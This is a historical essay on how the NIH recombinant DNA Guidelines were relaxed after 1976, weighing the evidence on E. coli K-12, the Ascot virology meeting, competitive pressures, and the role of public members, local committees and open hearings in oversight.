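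In July 1981, NIH exempted work with K-12 from the Guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 1982), so the same researcher could do the whole experiment on an open bench with ordinary K-12. Five years earlier, it had required the strictest precautions. The exemption had conditions, including on the type of plasmid and on large volumes, but a normal laboratory cloning experiment met them easily.

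### Who had to prove their case in 1976

One principle of the 1976 Guidelines was that containment should start high, because estimates of the hazard were speculative, and come down only with substantial new information. People who wanted looser rules therefore had to produce the evidence.

Daniel Callahan, a bioethicist, gave the clearest argument for this at the February hearing. He said that nobody has a moral duty to do research, however commendable it is, but everybody has a duty not to harm others. When the hazards are uncertain, policy should give the benefit of the doubt to the "worriers". He found the draft rules reasonable and prudent by this standard. Sinsheimer added that a mistake might be irreversible, because a government can stop the production of a pesticide such as DDT but cannot recall an organism that reproduces.

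Callahan's argument is weaker if stopping research also harms people. Delaying insulin or a vaccine can do harm, and Callahan's rule gives no way to weigh that harm against a hazard that may not exist. Baltimore, who also spoke at the hearing, pointed out that DNA had been recombining in nature for aeons. He thought people should focus on the particular molecules that might be dangerous rather than on the joining of DNA in general.

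NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) explained that confidence in the rules rested essentially on scientists' judgment, because there was little experience with the experiments. Scientists believed that harmful organisms were very unlikely to escape and that an escape would probably do no serious damage, but NIH acknowledged that they might be wrong.

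Several people at the hearing wanted NIH to test how dangerous the research was. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, proposed that NIH carry out the most hazardous experiments in P4 laboratories, so that evidence could settle the debate and NIH could adjust the rules. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the RAC, divided the problem into three probabilities that researchers could measure: that an organism would escape, that it would survive outside, and that it would do harm if it survived. An accident would require all three events, so the total risk would be low if any one of them was very unlikely.

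### Whether K-12 survives in the gut

Earlier experiments in which people and calves swallowed K-12 had provided some evidence on its survival. The bacteria usually failed to settle in the bowel and hardly multiplied on their way through, even after doses in the billions. A person in a laboratory accident would probably swallow only a few hundred or a few thousand.

But researchers recovered living K-12 from the faeces of people who had swallowed it in broth or milk. A surviving cell might pass its plasmid to a hardier strain already living in the gut. The permitted plasmids cannot transfer on their own, so the K-12 cell must pick up a helper plasmid from another bacterium before it can pass the foreign DNA to a third. Researchers had looked for this two-step transfer in calves whose feed contained antibiotics, which favour bacteria with resistance plasmids, and estimated its frequency at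 no more than about one in ten billion per calf per day.

The bacterial virus lambda, another common carrier, also survived poorly. Stomach acid and drying destroy it, and most gut *E. coli* resist infection by it. In one test, people swallowed up to 100 billion lambda particles, and researchers found no infectious lambda in their faeces.

These results were encouraging, but the NIH document that reports them warned against applying them to everyone. Whether a bacterium settles in the gut depends on what already lives there, and antibiotics can make it easier for a new one to settle. The draft rules therefore told people to avoid K-12 experiments while taking antibiotics and for seven days afterwards, and told people with certain stomach conditions to avoid the work.

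### The meeting at Falmouth

In June 1977 NIH's advisers took the question to specialists in gut infections at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* summarises the outcome as a consensus that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen.

There is a good biological reason to believe this. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive the stomach, attach itself to the bowel, compete with the bacteria already there, damage its host and spread to other people. A typical experiment adds at most one gene to a bacterium that already has thousands. A toxin gene might make K-12 produce a poison, but it would not make the bacterium good at living in people.

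The consensus also covered only K-12 itself, and not what would happen if K-12 transferred its foreign DNA to a strain that already thrives in the gut. Some participants protested afterwards that the meeting had not agreed that such transfer was unlikely. The calf experiments suggest that transfer is very rare with the permitted plasmids, so the objection does not overturn the main conclusion. But it shows that the safety of K-12 depended on the choice of plasmid as well as on the weakness of the host.

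### The meeting at Ascot

The Falmouth meeting had not settled how risky it was to clone viral DNA. The 1976 rules required P4 containment for cloning SV40 DNA in weakened bacteria, but researchers could work with the whole infectious virus under conditions equivalent to P2. Many virologists thought this difference was absurd, although it made sense if bacteria might carry viral genes into places that the virus could not reach by itself.

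The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, pushed for a review. Its committee on recombinant DNA concluded in November 1977 that the American rules for viral DNA were far too strict. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, repeated this conclusion at an NIH hearing the next month and proposed a joint meeting. The meeting took place at Ascot, England, on January 27–29, 1978. Tooze organised it with Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH scientists who were studying the risks experimentally.

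After three days the virologists at Ascot concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than handling the infectious virus or its bare DNA, and usually less risky. Viral DNA inside a bacterium lacks the protein coat that gets a virus into animal cells efficiently, and it would have to get out of the bacterium and into an animal cell before it could do anything. The participants recommended much lower containment for cloning DNA from most viruses.

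Their comparison is useful because virologists had long experience of handling the viruses. But it assumes that a virus's DNA is dangerous only in the ways that the virus is, an assumption researchers were still testing in 1978.

### Polyoma virus in mice

Rowe, Martin and their colleagues put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents, into K-12 and looked for infection in mice. They chose polyoma because it infects mice so easily that infection ought to appear if bacteria could deliver working viral DNA to an animal. They published the results in 1979.

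When researchers injected mice with bare viral DNA, the average infective dose was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that swallowed microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. Cutting the circular DNA open made it about five times less infectious when injected. Live bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid did not infect mice, whether swallowed or injected.

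These results support the conclusion from Ascot. The injection tests are more informative than the feeding tests, because bare polyoma DNA does not infect mice by mouth even in large amounts. A negative feeding result is therefore weak evidence about whether putting the DNA in bacteria adds protection.

The results from hamsters were less reassuring. About 10% of newborn hamsters developed tumours after the researchers injected intact polyoma DNA into their abdomens, compared with 50% when the researchers first cut the same amount of DNA with EcoRI. Cutting the DNA made it less infectious in mice but more likely to cause tumours in hamsters, so a test for infection could miss some of the cancer risk that Pollack had feared in 1971. However, these hamsters received purified DNA by injection, which is very different from swallowing a few bacteria.

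EMBO sponsored a separate polyoma test, which it had proposed in February 1976. The experiment took about two years of complicated work, including getting approval from a British government committee and using facilities at Porton Down, Britain's microbiological defence centre. Researchers exposed cultured mouse cells to recombinant molecules containing polyoma DNA. None of the molecules was as infectious as polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less so.

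Both groups studied one virus, and nobody ran an equivalent test for each of the thousands of other genes that scientists wanted to clone. The results support the general argument that putting dangerous DNA into K-12 makes it harder for the DNA to reach an animal's cells, but they do not prove it for every gene or host.

### The revision of December 1978

NIH issued the first major revision of its guidelines on December 22, 1978. The revision lowered the containment required for most experiments, exempted those NIH considered least hazardous, and adopted the Ascot recommendations with a few changes. It also added a regular procedure for further revisions and widened the committee's membership.

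NIH based the change mainly on the meetings and on earlier knowledge of K-12. Rowe and Martin did not publish the polyoma experiments until 1979, when the results became an argument for loosening the rules further. The Scientist says that the moratorium on cloning viral tumour genes lasted until that year. The 1976 rules had formally allowed some of this work, but few laboratories could meet the conditions.

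Cassata and de Chadarevian add that the new version suggested moving the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. In 1976 it had been on scientists who wanted less containment.

It was reasonable to expect anyone who still feared an ordinary experiment with E. coli K-12 to explain how it would do harm. Nobody can prove that every possible combination of genes is harmless, so requiring such proof would have prevented any loosening of the rules. By 1978, researchers had also completed more than 250 studies that involved building and growing recombinant DNA.

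But the shift also favours people with laboratories. A scientist who wants to clone a gene usually has the money, equipment and skill to test its safety, which a worried neighbour or environmental group lacks. When the burden falls on the critics, a hazard may go untested because no one who worries about it can afford the test. NIH reduced this problem by paying for risk research itself. It proposed a programme in April 1979, adopted a final plan that September and held a workshop in April 1980.

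The same principle later spread through American policy on biotechnology. Wolt and Wolf describe the 1980s federal framework for biotechnology products as requiring proof that regulation was warranted. Under a 1992 update, agencies were to address risks that were "real and significant rather than hypothetical or remote". The 1976 Guidelines would not have met that standard, because they dealt almost entirely with hypothetical risks.

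### From exemptions to a vote on voluntary rules

Once the Guidelines included a procedure for changing them, NIH used it often. Talbot lists thirteen sets of changes and decisions between April 1979 and August 1982, about one every three months. Over that period NIH exempted many more classes of experiment, reduced containment requirements for most of the rest, and required prior approval less often.

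The biggest changes concerned K-12. In January 1980 NIH let most K-12 experiments go ahead at P1 with ordinary EK1 strains, so few researchers still needed the weakened ones. The exemption followed in July 1981. EMBO's committee had called in February 1980 for a "radical simplification" along similar lines, with rules that separated the great majority of experiments, which it thought posed insignificant risks, from the very few for which someone could still make a scientific case for concern.

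Some scientists thought the rules were no longer needed. In 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist and RAC member, proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code, so that an institution could ignore them without risking its NIH funding. The proposal followed from the evidence on K-12, because penalties are hard to justify when most experts no longer believe in the danger that the rules were meant to prevent.

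Opponents worried that cities and states would write their own rules if the federal ones became optional. Several had already made the NIH Guidelines compulsory, including Berkeley, Princeton, New York State and Maryland. The evidence on K-12 also did not cover releasing organisms outdoors or cloning genes for potent toxins, which the Guidelines still restricted.

The committee rejected the voluntary code in February 1982 and recommended a simpler set of mandatory rules, which NIH published on April 21. Talbot, an NIH official, confirmed in 1983 that the Guidelines still bound institutions with NIH funding, and that some experiments still needed approval from both NIH and the local biosafety committee. Rejecting the voluntary code was probably right, because the exemptions had already removed most of the burden from ordinary cloning. A voluntary code would mainly have weakened control over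 the experiments that scientists understood least.

### What a clean record can prove

By 1983, according to Talbot, researchers in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years, and nobody had demonstrated any actual hazard. This record alone may not be enough to show that the risk was low.

A record without accidents is much stronger evidence against frequent harm than against a rare disaster. Suppose that each clone has the same small chance *p* of causing a detectable accident. The chance of seeing no accident in *n* clones is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at least 5% only if *p* is no higher than about 3/*n*. A million clones without an accident therefore suggest that the risk is below about three in a million per clone. With a risk close to that limit, another ten million clones could still cause about thirty accidents.

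The calculation also assumes that the clones are alike, but scientists made many of them under containment, with weakened bacteria, and the Guidelines had kept the most worrying genes out of the sample. A good record under strict rules partly shows that the rules worked, or at least did no harm to safety, but it cannot by itself show what would have happened without them.

Someone would also have to notice an accident. A slight increase in cancer twenty years later would be harder to detect than an outbreak of severe diarrhoea among laboratory staff. Laboratories had to plan for accidents, report serious illnesses and, where appropriate, test workers' blood, but these measures fell far short of a systematic study of everyone exposed. Exempting K-12 made such a study harder, because researchers no longer had to register most experiments.

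The case for loosening the rules therefore depended on both the clean record and the laboratory evidence. The gut experiments gave reason to expect that K-12 would not spread, and the polyoma tests showed that viral DNA became less dangerous inside bacteria. The absence of accidents was consistent with those findings. NIH also relaxed the rules in steps, so scientists gained experience with less containment before each further step. Scientists have now used K-12 on open benches for more than forty years, with no known outbreak from it.

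The laboratory record with K-12 is much weaker evidence about other organisms and uses. For example, growing millions of K-12 clones in flasks could not establish that frost-preventing bacteria would be safe in a potato field.

### Pressure from competitors

The historian of science Susan Wright has argued that politics drove much of this change. Her book *Molecular Politics* has a chapter on the politics of risk assessment under the heading "Defusing the Controversy". According to Yi, the sociologist of science Sheldon Krimsky and other scholars made much the same complaint as Brandt, that Asilomar reduced the subject to technical risk. If their criticism is right, better data on K-12 could settle only the narrow question the scientists had chosen to ask.

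There is plenty of evidence of pressure. In 1974, European biologists suspected that the Americans were calling for a moratorium while planning to continue with their own early results. Once the Americans had written strict rules, Europeans pressed them not to make the rules stricter. Charles Weissmann, a Swiss member of EMBO's committee, wrote to Stetten at NIH in early 1976 that the limited evidence did not justify any further tightening. That April, the science journalist Nicholas Wade described EMBO's influence over the American rules as a kind of veto power.

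The most effective example came from France, where the authorities and EMBO approved an experiment with fragments of adenovirus, a common virus, in a P3 laboratory. The American rules allowed the same work only at P4. Tooze told the NIH hearing in December 1977 that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not, and the *New York Times* reported it. The Ascot meeting took place just over a month later. Cassata and de Chadarevian note that EMBO wanted its risk experiments to help loosen the rules as well as identify real dangers.

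Commercial competition added to the pressure. Yi finds that the race to clone insulin became intense after Asilomar, and that by the late 1970s safety concerns were drawing less attention than complaints about how regulation and patenting affected scientific competition and life in the laboratory.

The environmental writer Donella Meadows made a more serious charge, that politics affected the experiments themselves, in a newspaper column based on Wright's research. She reported that scientists planning the risk tests chose weakened bacteria because they feared public controversy and tighter regulation. In the transcript of their meeting, one scientist said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would be politically unwise. Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". According to the version published by Grist, the tests still produced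 tumours in some animals and no major journal published those results.

If Meadows reproduced the quotations fairly, they show that at least some of the scientists wanted a reassuring answer before they began. But the choice of a weak host matters less than it might seem, because NIH relaxed the rules most for that host. Testing K-12 was the right way to decide whether K-12 was safe, but a poor way to decide whether all genetic engineering was. Meadows says that speakers at a 1979 NIH press conference came close to claiming that all of it was safe. The accusation of suppression is harder to assess. Rowe, Martin and colleagues published the awkward hamster result that year, but it concerned purified viral DNA, and Meadows was writing about bacteria.

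The organisers of the Ascot meeting are also open to criticism. Rowe belonged to the RAC, ran NIH's risk experiments and helped to convene the experts whose advice then shaped the rules. The British committee that oversaw genetic manipulation, which included members of the public, received no official invitation. A different group of virologists might have reached the same conclusion, but the choice of participants made it easier for critics to distrust the result.

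Defenders of the loosening reply that the original fears were themselves conjecture. Some scientists who had signed the 1974 letter used that word about four years later, and said that experience had strikingly changed their view of the risks. On this view, the strict 1976 rules had never rested on evidence of danger, so NIH did not need extraordinary evidence to relax them. Following the rules was also expensive. EMBO's sister laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility that became obsolete soon after it opened, because the rules had changed.

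The reply is strong on K-12. It gives less support to the broader claim that the fears were unreasonable, because scientists in 1974 lacked the later evidence and had good reason to seek it before going ahead. Competition probably explains why NIH moved so quickly and why it started with the experiments that European rivals were already doing. But most of the relaxation depended on K-12's failure to colonise the human gut, which was true regardless of competitive pressure.

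## Public members

Critics distrusted the loosening of the rules partly because the scientists who judged the risks often wanted to do the experiments themselves. From the end of 1978, the RAC also had a sizeable minority of public members, whom the government appointed for reasons other than expertise in gene splicing. The term "public member" can mean several things.

- A lay person has no professional knowledge of the subject and weighs the evidence as a juror would.
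- An expert in another field, such as law, ethics or ecology, knows things that molecular biologists do not.
- A representative speaks for people whom the decision affects, such as laboratory technicians, patients or a laboratory's neighbours.
- A critic already objects to the research or to the way scientists control it, and may be a scientist too.

One person can fit several of these descriptions, but they are not interchangeable. A committee with two law professors may still have nobody who can speak for the technician who handles the cultures. A lay person also could not have made up for the weakness that NIH Director Fredrickson later saw in the 1976 Guidelines. He wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who drafted them should have brought in other disciplines, above all experts on infection.

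### When non-scientists joined the RAC

The RAC's first thirteen members were all scientists or physicians, as were the three who joined soon afterwards. The Institute of Medicine says that Fredrickson originally planned for one-third of the members to be nonscientists, and that these included ethicists, theologians and university presidents. This cannot be true of the founding, since Fredrickson was not yet Director and a December letter from NIH (1974) shows Berg still writing to Robert Stone about setting up the committee. The Institute was probably describing the committee after 1978.

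By 1977 the RAC had two members from outside the sciences, the ethicist LeRoy Walters and the political scientist Emmette Redford. But NIH mostly kept public advice separate from technical advice. It usually reviews research in two tiers, with scientists judging the technical questions before a second body considers policy. The RAC drafted the 1976 Guidelines, and Fredrickson took the draft to the February 1976 hearing of his own advisory committee, which NIH had supplemented with consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. Callahan argued there for giving the worriers the benefit of the doubt.

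Not everyone welcomed a public hearing. In December 1975, Stetten, the RAC's chairman, telephoned NIH Director Fredrickson from the meeting in La Jolla, California, to tell him that the country had its rules. Stetten returned with his shoulders drooping and reported that Fredrickson wanted a public hearing.

The hearing changed the draft only modestly. According to Fredrickson, NIH mainly added administrative structure and turned some of the "shoulds" into "shalls". Separating the tiers let scientists work through the technical details without interruption, but it also meant the public's advisers saw the plan only after the scientists had chosen its basic design.

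### The 1978 enlargement

Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, merged the two tiers. When NIH sent its revised Guidelines to the department for clearance in 1978, his staff took a close interest in their legal and administrative aspects. Peter Libassi, the department's general counsel, chaired a public hearing in September. He and NIH officials then discussed the testimony and 170 letters, and met separately with environmentalists, drug companies and members of local biosafety committees.

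The RAC would now consider technical and policy questions together and have more public members. The Secretary, instead of the NIH Director, would appoint its members. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that 14 new members joined on December 29, 1978, a week after NIH published the revision, and that six of them were not biologists. The new chairman was Ray Thornton, an Arkansas congressman whose subcommittee had held hearings on gene splicing in 1977.

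Several scientists, including Berg, protested. According to the National Library of Medicine, they feared that laymen would not understand the complex scientific issues. In January 1979 the director of the National Science Foundation told Fredrickson that Berg and a few others were urging the foundation to stop following the NIH Guidelines in protest. Fredrickson warned that abandoning the Guidelines would only lead to a presidential order and a law.

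Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, objected to the way Califano had appointed the members. This was a stronger objection than the one about laymen's understanding, because a politician who picks a committee can also bias it. But leaving the choice to the NIH Director would have been a problem too, since NIH paid for the research. Fredrickson, also cautious, described the merged committee as an experiment to be tried only with the RAC. He hoped to persuade Califano that NIH's ordinary review system was mostly the best one.

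### Later members

The RAC still had 25 members in July 1996, when NIH proposed replacing it with a body of six to ten, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), a notice from that November. The committee survived, but its members voted 12 to 0, with two abstentions, to cut their number to 15, and NIH reserved at least eight of those seats for scientific authorities. By 2014 the NIH Director was again appointing the members, and the RAC could have up to 21. Most had to be scientists, and at least four, just under a fifth of a full committee, had to have expert knowledge of matters such as ethics, law, environmental safety or the protection of research subjects.

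This rule asked for experts in other fields and did not require any lay people. The public members who served in the 1990s were such experts. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1993) lists Walters as chair and includes among the members Alexander Capron and Nancy Buc, from the law firm Weil, Gotshal and Manges. Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke at Asilomar, had told the scientists there that the public would have to be involved, and that "the public" meant government and the law.

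Public members who are professors or partners in law firms can question a proposal competently from the first day. A lawyer, for example, can see that a consent form is misleading without knowing how to splice a gene. But these members have a lot in common with senior scientists, including their education and often their employers. Patients and technicians may worry about different things.

### Outside members on local committees

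The 1978 revision also put outsiders on the institutional biosafety committees. By 2014, each committee needed at least five members, including at least two with no other affiliation with the institution (NIH, 2014). Under the charter at UNT Health, a health-sciences university in Texas, the two outsiders are expected to represent the surrounding community's interests in health and the environment.

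An unaffiliated member need not be a lay person. A biologist from another university across town would count, even one who did the same kind of work. The minimum of two outsiders is also the same for a committee of any size, so they could be 40% of a committee of five or 10% of a committee of twenty.

Still, the rule changed who sat on the committees. NIH (2001), summarizing a conference on biosafety committees, describes the typical early committee as university employees, mostly faculty and officials. They reviewed their own colleagues, whose grants helped support the university.

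Local review became more important as NIH loosened its rules. From January 1980, many researchers who worked with *E. coli* K-12 had to notify only their local committee, without sending the details to NIH. The local committees did not always want this work. A letter from their representatives prompted the RAC to vote in 1981 to exempt K-12 altogether. That summer a RAC working group suggested dropping the detailed rules on local committee membership, but the requirement for at least two outsiders was still in force in 2014.

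Dutton and Hochheimer (1982) assessed the arrangement as an experiment in *Institutional biosafety committees and public participation*, a *Nature* article that looked at committees in California. According to the encyclopedia article *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, the two accused some committees of meeting too rarely or too informally to do their job adequately. The Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, was making the same accusation more than twenty years later.

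The criticism especially weakens the case for outside members. A professor on the committee can learn about the next laboratory over lunch with the person who runs it, while an outsider depends on meetings and papers. If the chairman settles most applications by telephone, the outsider may satisfy the rule without ever influencing a decision. But an accusation against some committees does not establish how common the problem was.

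The San Francisco breach of 1977 suggests another weakness of relying on community representatives, who would probably have heard nothing about it. Even the chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard about the forbidden cloning only as a rumour, through a technician. A representative of the technicians might have learned of it earlier, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon required committees to include one.

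### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Cambridge gave lay people much more control over the decision than NIH ever did. In the spring of 1976, Harvard's molecular biologists planned to turn two rooms into a P3 laboratory with $500,000 from NIH. Opposition within the university came mainly from the biologist Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate in physiology, according to Leber's *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (2025), a German study of how historians recorded the dispute. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, read about the plan in a local weekly, talked to Hubbard and Wald, and proposed a public hearing.

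The city council held two hearings, on June 23 and July 7, before overflowing audiences. At the second, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. It also voted to set up a review board.

James Sullivan, the city manager, had to choose the board's members. Some people wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. Sullivan rejected this because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted knowledgeable scientists because the subject was complex. He chose nine laymen instead, according to The Harvard Crimson, and gave them two months to advise the council on whether the research might harm the city's residents.

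The board, chaired by Daniel Hayes, took about five months and finished with eight members. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead safely in P3 laboratories, under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

In February the council made almost all of the recommendations law, also by a unanimous vote. Even Vellucci voted for them. Leber calls the ordinance the first local law in the country to regulate recombinant DNA experiments. It required safety training for people who did the work and, as the National Library of Medicine notes, required biohazard committees to include representatives of laboratory technicians. Another group of citizens, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, then took over part of the job. In *DNA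 Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*, Dahl (1977) describes three former board members advising the committee that December on how to monitor the research.

The Harvard Crimson reported that both Wald and Matthew Meselson, the chairman of Harvard's biochemistry department, praised the board. Wald had opposed the research that the board had just allowed, so his praise is unusually good evidence that people thought the procedure fair. The council's movement from a five-to-four vote to a unanimous one is further evidence. The procedure delayed scientists' P3 work by about seven months. Time's *Doomsday* says that most scientists were relieved, because they had feared that local governments would impose a jumble of crippling restrictions.

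Cambridge is weaker evidence that citizens reach different conclusions from scientists. The board mostly endorsed NIH's rules, and its additions concerned how people would carry them out. Its question was also as narrow as Asilomar's. Sullivan had asked about harm to residents, not about patents, weapons or the redesign of human beings.

Leber argues that later writers made Cambridge into a myth, treating it as a model of public participation and the dramatic climax of the controversy, when the events were less revolutionary than that. He thinks an oral history project at MIT encouraged this by putting Cambridge at the centre of its collection, and that historians and activists repeated the bias. The scholars he names include Sheldon Krimsky, who was not a detached observer, having sat on the Cambridge board and then on the RAC from 1978 to 1981. Leber's criticism is mainly about the story's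 importance and does not cast doubt on the hours of testimony or the unanimous verdict.

### The argument from legitimacy

The usual argument for public members is that they make a committee's decisions more legitimate, meaning that other people have better reason to accept them. It has five premises.

1. Safety rules for uncertain risks depend on values as well as facts.
2. Scientists have a personal stake in their research, so they should not settle questions of value alone.
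3. People from outside the field can understand the issues well enough to judge them.
4. Public members judge on behalf of the public.
5. Public members can affect what the committee decides.

The claim about values is hard to dispute. Biologists can estimate how often a plasmid moves from one bacterium to another, but they cannot determine by experiment how low that rate must be for the work to be acceptable. Molecular biology also gave RAC members no special authority on whether the Guidelines should prohibit the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, which the committee considered in June 1982. It decided against a prohibition because it thought the 1972 international convention already covered such work.

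Some scientists accepted that they had a conflict of interest. In a statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), one wrote of scientists' own work that "we can hardly trust ourselves to be altruistic," and wanted people other than animal virologists and molecular geneticists on the review committees. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* listed what a scientist stood to gain from moving fast, including publications, appointments, colleagues' esteem and eventually a way into business and government.

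But a stake in the result does not make someone wrong. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter delayed their own experiments, and those who later called K-12 safe appear to have been right. Outsiders can have interests too, such as a patient who may want a trial to begin sooner than is wise. The argument depends only on the claim that scientists should not be the sole judges, and the San Francisco breach is enough to support that.

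Berg objected to the claim that outsiders can understand the issues. Cambridge is the best answer to him, since lay people there, given enough time, reached a verdict that both a supporter and an opponent of the research respected. But they spent about 100 hours on one question. RAC members had to review a stream of technical proposals at occasional meetings, and a lay member could easily have got lost in the containment rules. Fredrickson thought the 1976 hearing had shown how hard it is to hold "a town meeting on molecular biology".

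Berg was also wrong about who counted as an expert and who as a layman. At Asilomar, the members of the plasmid panel had admitted they had too little experience with organisms that cause epidemics. A public health doctor would have been more expert on that subject than they were. Most members of any committee on a new technology will be outside their own field for much of the discussion and will have to rely on asking other people good questions.

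The claim that public members speak for the public is the weakest part of the argument. The Secretary or the NIH Director chose the RAC's public members, often for their professional distinction, and citizens could neither elect nor remove them. Being able to explain several moral views clearly does not entitle an ethicist to choose among them for everyone else. Science for the People wanted popular control through organisations such as labour unions, whose members could at least hold a representative to account.

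Cambridge partly avoided this problem. An appointed official picked the board, but elected councillors made the final decision, and residents could vote them out. The RAC reported to an unelected Director. Its public members could still raise concerns that scientists had missed, which is a good reason to have them, though a different one from representing the public.

### Votes and influence

The public members could in principle have decided a close vote. The RAC's first vote on the frost bacteria was seven to five, so one person changing sides would have produced a tie. The five opponents helped bring about a smaller experiment, but one cannot tell from the totals whether any of them was a public member. The committee's questions are not clear evidence of the public members' influence either, because they were the kind an ecologist would ask.

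In February 1982, the committee voted 17 to 3 for mandatory rules over a voluntary code. The public members could not have won this vote on their own. Johnson gives the count but does not name the dissenters. Most of the 17 must have been scientists unless an unusually large number of public members attended. The winning proposal came from Susan Gottesman, a biologist who chaired the committee's working group on the Guidelines. If public members wanted to keep the penalties for breaking the rules, they succeeded because most of the scientists wanted to keep them too.

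So these votes do not show whether public members ever changed an outcome. People can affect a decision before anyone votes on it. Thornton and Walters both chaired the committee, and a chairman has a good deal of control over a discussion. Scientists may also prepare a proposal differently when they know they will have to explain it to a lawyer.

According to the Institute of Medicine, one member asked the RAC in the early 1990s to look at reports of harm to patients in gene transfer trials, and the committee began to review them twice a year. The Institute does not give the member's name or profession, but a small minority can have this kind of influence because asking for information is easier than winning a vote.

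Having public members also did not guarantee that the public would accept a decision. David Bazelon, a federal appeals judge, had warned NIH in 1976 that "if the public doesn't accept it, it just isn't worth a God-dam". By 1983 the RAC had included a group of public members for more than four years, but environmental groups still sued over the frost experiment, and Bazelon's court upheld the order blocking it. Better knowledge of ecology would have done more to prevent that defeat than adding another lawyer or ethicist.

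## Open meetings and public records

People who did not sit on the RAC could still follow its work and comment on it. Openness means that anyone can watch the meetings and read the records, participation means that anyone can also speak or send in comments, and influence means that those comments change the result. An open committee may still receive no comments, as happened with the frost bacteria application, or receive comments that do not change its decision.

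### What the law required

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 covers committees of outsiders that advise the US government. According to the Institute of Medicine, the act required the RAC to announce each meeting's time and place in advance, meet in the open, provide detailed transcripts and let the public participate. The committee could still close part of a meeting to discuss a company's secrets. FACA did not give the public a vote or oblige NIH to follow anyone's advice.

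NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee; Meeting* (1997) is a typical announcement. It appeared in the Federal Register on February 14 and gave the building, room and starting time for a meeting on March 6 and 7. A separate NIH notice (1997) invited comments on the rule changes the committee would consider there. NIH promised to copy any comment that arrived by February 27 and send it to the members before they met. The Director would decide on the changes afterwards.

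The time for comment could be very short. On November 22, 1996, NIH announced proposals for a meeting on December 9, and people had ten days to write if they wanted the members to see their comments beforehand (NIH 1996). Anyone who did not regularly read the Federal Register could easily miss the chance to comment. The comments NIH received were open to public inspection.

Members of the public could also speak at meetings. According to the NIH minutes for October 16, 1990, the chairman, Gerard McGarrity, said he would call first on the members assigned to review each item, then on other members, federal officials, and finally the general public. Attendees that day included an official from the Netherlands embassy, someone from the Department of Agriculture, and someone from the *Blue Sheet*, a trade newsletter.

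### The hearing of February 1976

Fredrickson did not have to hold a public hearing on the draft Guidelines, but he thought it was the only way to "decompress rising tensions" and prepare to defend his decisions, some of which he expected to end up in court.

The hearing took place on February 9 and 10, 1976, the dates given in Fredrickson's written decision. NIH's *Review of Proposed Guidelines Concerning Recombinant DNA Research* (1976) is the packet of papers for that meeting, the thirty-first of the Advisory Committee to the NIH Director. Some accounts date the hearing to June 1976, but that is the date of the final Guidelines, which NIH (1976) released on June 23.

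Critics had already changed the draft once by writing letters. The RAC produced a version at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975, and many people complained, most of them saying it was too lax. The committee appointed a new subcommittee under Elizabeth Kutter of Evergreen State College to revise it. In December the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item.

At the February hearing, some people wanted to ban experiments with DNA from primates, other mammals and birds, while others thought the rules for such work were already too strict. Some of the public commenters wanted to turn the Guidelines into federal regulations, which scientists generally opposed. Fredrickson sent a selection of the criticisms back to the RAC, which reconsidered them on April 1 and 2. He then answered the main points in a decision that NIH published with the Guidelines.

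| What some commenters wanted | What NIH did |
|---|---|
| A study of the research's effects on the environment | Ordered one, but issued the Guidelines before it was finished |
| Formal federal regulations | Postponed the question |
| An end to the use of *E. coli*, immediately or by a deadline | Kept the K-12 strain and refused to set a deadline |
| A ban on using the monkey virus SV40 to carry DNA | Allowed it under strict containment |
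| More caution with DNA from bacteria that do not naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | Raised containment from P2 and EK1 to either P2 and EK2 or P3 and EK1 |
| Informed consent from laboratory staff | Made investigators explain the hazards to staff, but did not require a consent form |
| Public access to local committees' decisions | Recommended that the committees keep minutes and let the public inspect them |

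These changes were more substantial than Fredrickson later remembered when he wrote that NIH had mainly added administrative structure. NIH also banned all outdoor releases, which the draft would have allowed after enough testing. But this change began with a comment from Roy Curtiss, a RAC member who had asked only for clearer tests and some form of review. A few other changes loosened the rules. For example, NIH lowered the biological containment for plant DNA from EK2 to EK1 on the advice of plant specialists.

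NIH was most willing to accept requests that added precautions or paperwork. It refused or postponed those that would have stopped a major line of research or taken away its control of the rules. Fredrickson's decision combines what people said at the hearing with what they wrote afterwards, so one cannot tell how much the hearing itself influenced these choices.

In August 1976, NIH published the transcript of the hearing and all the letters Fredrickson received. By the end of 1978 the published record ran to 4,015 pages in four volumes, and about 600 public libraries held copies. Critics could therefore compare the testimony and letters with what NIH did.

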